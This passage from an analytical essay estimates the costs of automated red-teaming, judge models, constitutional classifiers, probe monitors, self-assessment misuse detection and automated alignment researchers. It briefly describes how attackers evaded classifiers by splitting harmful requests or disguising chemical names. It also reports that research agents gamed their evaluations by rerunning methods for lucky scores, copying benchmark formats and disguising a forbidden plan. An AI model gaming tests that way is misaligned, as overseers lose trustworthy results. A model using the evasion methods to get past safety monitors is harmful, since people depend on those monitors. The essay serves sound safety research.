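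The $40 and 13 hours reported in ARES cover only the repair of a scorer that was already very good, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. They exclude the cost of collecting that model's data and training it, as well as what other developers spent on the attacker, the safety filter and the public datasets that limited over-refusal. A team that can download all of these for free would also pay roughly $40, but one that needs a scorer for a new language or an unusual policy might have to pay for much more of this work itself.

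A second pass would also take more computing time than the first. After the repair, 4.3% of attempts produced failures, down from 63.5%, so finding another 4,000 failures would take about 15 times as long if each attempt takes the same computing time. That would be 133 hours on the same machine, or more than 1,000 GPU-hours. If half of the flags were wrong, which is possible given the judge's uncertain error rate, the computing time per real failure would double.

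The search method also affects running time. *ARES* reports needing 6.75 hours to collect 3,000 successful prompts, compared with 8.5 for FERRET, 12 for FLIRT and 28 for APRT. The researchers rebuilt the other three methods themselves, so the original versions might be faster.

A good scorer can shorten the search for attacks. FERRET (2024) writes several variants of an attack and uses a scorer to decide which to keep. With a trained scorer, it reached a 75% attack success rate in 45% less time. The same percentage saving on the search in ARES would be about 32 GPU-hours, more than repairing the reward model took. ARES already uses scores to guide its search, though, so it would probably gain less. The saving also depends on the successes being real, because a scorer that counted many failed attacks as successes would also reach 75% sooner.

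All these figures are tiny next to the computing that OpenAI spent on GPT-Red.

### The time a judge takes

A slow judge delays training because the attacker can't learn from an attack until the judge has scored it. In the Commonwealth Bank's reported runs, the attacker wrote 48 attacks in each of 50 rounds, so the judge had 2,400 attacks to score. Each second it takes per attack adds 40 minutes to the run if it scores them one at a time, but only 50 seconds if it scores all 48 in a round at once. A slow judge is therefore tolerable if the developer can afford to run many copies of it.

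Training a smaller judge is another option, but it has an upfront cost. The bank's small model, Laya, was trained on about 48,500 verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8, as many as Opus would give in 20 full runs. The bank could take those verdicts from recorded attacks, but a developer who had to buy them would need more than 20 runs to recover the cost.

Speeds are comparable only when judges do the same task. A judge that is faster at finding a phone number in a prompt may not be faster at deciding whether a long response achieved the attacker's goal.

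### Cheaper classifiers in use

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers consisted of one classifier that read the user's prompt and another that read the model's answer. Anthropic reported that they increased the compute needed to run the protected model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past both classifiers by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

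In the next version, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small one costs about a third as much to run. If the larger one costs 1 unit per conversation and the small one passes on a share *f*, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + f$$

With *f* at 0.1, this is 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the larger one makes the final decision.

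The final version adds a linear probe, which uses numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. Let ψ be a list of those numbers at one point in the text. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\psi+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. This needs little more than one multiplication for each number, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. The researchers average the value of w·ψ + b over several tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, if one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which gives a probability of only 20%.

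The table estimates how much each system would add to the cost of the protected model. It starts from the 23% reported for the first version and assumes that the protected model stays the same.

| System | Cost relative to the exchange classifier | Estimated extra computing | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.67 | 23% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
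| Exchange classifier | 1 | 35% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 0.19 | 6% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Less than 0.025 | Less than 1% | Lowest rate of the four |

The headline 40-fold saving compares the last row with the exchange classifier, which cost more than the original system. Compared with the original system, the saving is about 27-fold. Some of the saving comes from newer models and faster software, not from the two-stage design. Updating the larger classifier alone cut costs by a factor of 3, out of the total factor of 5.4 reported for the two-stage system without probes.

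Safety did not get measurably worse in the tests as costs fell. The weaknesses in the table are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The counts are small, so the exchange classifier's apparent advantage over the original pair could be partly luck. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts working outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across the target questions. Refusals on real traffic fell from 3,800 to 500 per million conversations, or 0.05%.

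These savings may not carry over to an attack-and-repair loop. The two-stage design saves compute because most users ask harmless questions. In a loop, nearly every prompt is an attack, and Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples. If it sent 90% of conversations to the larger classifier, the design would use 1.23 units of compute on average, more than running the larger classifier on everything. It saves compute only when the small classifier sends on less than two thirds of conversations.

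A probe would still need little compute in a loop, but fine-tuning the target changes the activations the probe uses, so a probe trained on one version may be wrong about the next. Retraining the probe would also take little compute, but the developer would need labelled answers from the new version to check it. In an earlier post about such methods, Anthropic reports that a method adding one layer's worth of compute detected harm slightly better than a separate classifier that increased compute by about 25%. Anthropic also recommends testing such methods against attackers who adapt before trusting the results.

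### Models that grade their own conversations

Developers can also ask general models whether a question is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that this worked much better than specialised products on the market. But the same models often answered questions they had correctly labelled harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. For those questions, developers could use the model's own verdicts as a training signal, without a separate scorer.

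Anthropic uses a related method to detect misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling it to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so this assessment requires only a few more tokens.

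Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a 1% false-positive rate would make about 93% of the flags wrong.

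According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing costs. It also reports that Claude learned self-assessment from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that matched the stronger model's. This avoids much of the cost of human labelling, but Claude may learn the stronger model's mistakes.

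In these tests, at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. A developer with a small target model would therefore probably need a separate judge. Self-assessment worked well on unfamiliar kinds of harm. When the researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

Self-assessment did much worse when attackers could see the results. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block conversations immediately reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell what had triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic instead collects the flags without telling the user, groups them by organisation each night, and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. Grouping also makes false positives less damaging, since one mistaken flag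 is not enough to single out an account.

In an attack-and-repair loop, the attacker learns from the verdict on every attempt, so the discouraging 54% is more relevant than the encouraging 78%. If the target is also the scorer, training changes both at once, and a target that fails to recognise a harmful request may miss the same harm when it grades its answer. Self-assessment could still help by selecting which conversations a more expensive judge should read.

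### Automated researchers

The most ambitious attempt to save labour has AI agents develop the safety fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten problems, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training code, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor and received its scores on several public safety benchmarks. They could build on one another's results.

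An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960, the same as 6.4 hours of human work. Trying 150 methods for one problem would take another 75 GPU-hours of training, which is less than one pass of ARES.

In this design, the benchmarks take over the scorer's job of deciding which repair is best. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the new model has closed:

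$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A geometric mean combines the results by multiplying the *n* values and taking the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on the third, its ordinary average is 63% but its geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to win by exploiting a weakness in a single test.

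The best methods improved results on all ten problems, using benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods. The highest of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. If all the methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score on a test with 200 questions could easily be 9 percentage points above the true value.

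In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset contained about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. By contrast, Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The early version of Opus had already had some alignment training, so the 2,400 examples don't account for all of its score, but the experiment still shows that a good automatic test can replace a lot of labelling.

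### The cost of a test worth trusting

Automated researchers reduce the need for labelled training data and for people to run experiments, but they rely much more heavily on the tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

Chen and colleagues checked each benchmark by hand, reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten problems, they would have read 2,000 to 3,000 items. At an assumed five minutes per item and $150 an hour, the checking would cost $25,000 to $37,500, compared with at most $9,600 for the agents. This estimate excludes the cost of writing the benchmarks, which were already public.

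One good benchmark is not enough, because when the agents improved their score on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Developers also have to find harder tests as models become safer, much as attackers in a repair loop have to find harder prompts. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, because a test that a model nearly passes leaves too little room to measure improvement.

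A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the checks were necessary and added to the cost.

Measuring side effects also takes many test prompts. In the main experiments, a method failed the side-effects check if it clearly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. The check used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so it could miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Every method passed, even though instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a fall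 of 3 points would take roughly 16 times as many prompts.

These three tests also don't measure over-refusal. In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The main experiments had no such rule, so some of the improvement on jailbreaks could have come from extra refusals.

Verifying a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. If a scorer raises no false alarms on *n* harmless conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Having people check that these conversations are harmless, at two minutes each, would take 200 hours and cost about $1,700 at the Beijing wage or $30,000 at the researchers' rate.

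Testing against determined attackers costs even more. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's classifiers. At $150 an hour, that time would be worth $255,000, more than 1,200 times the estimated computing cost of one ARES run.
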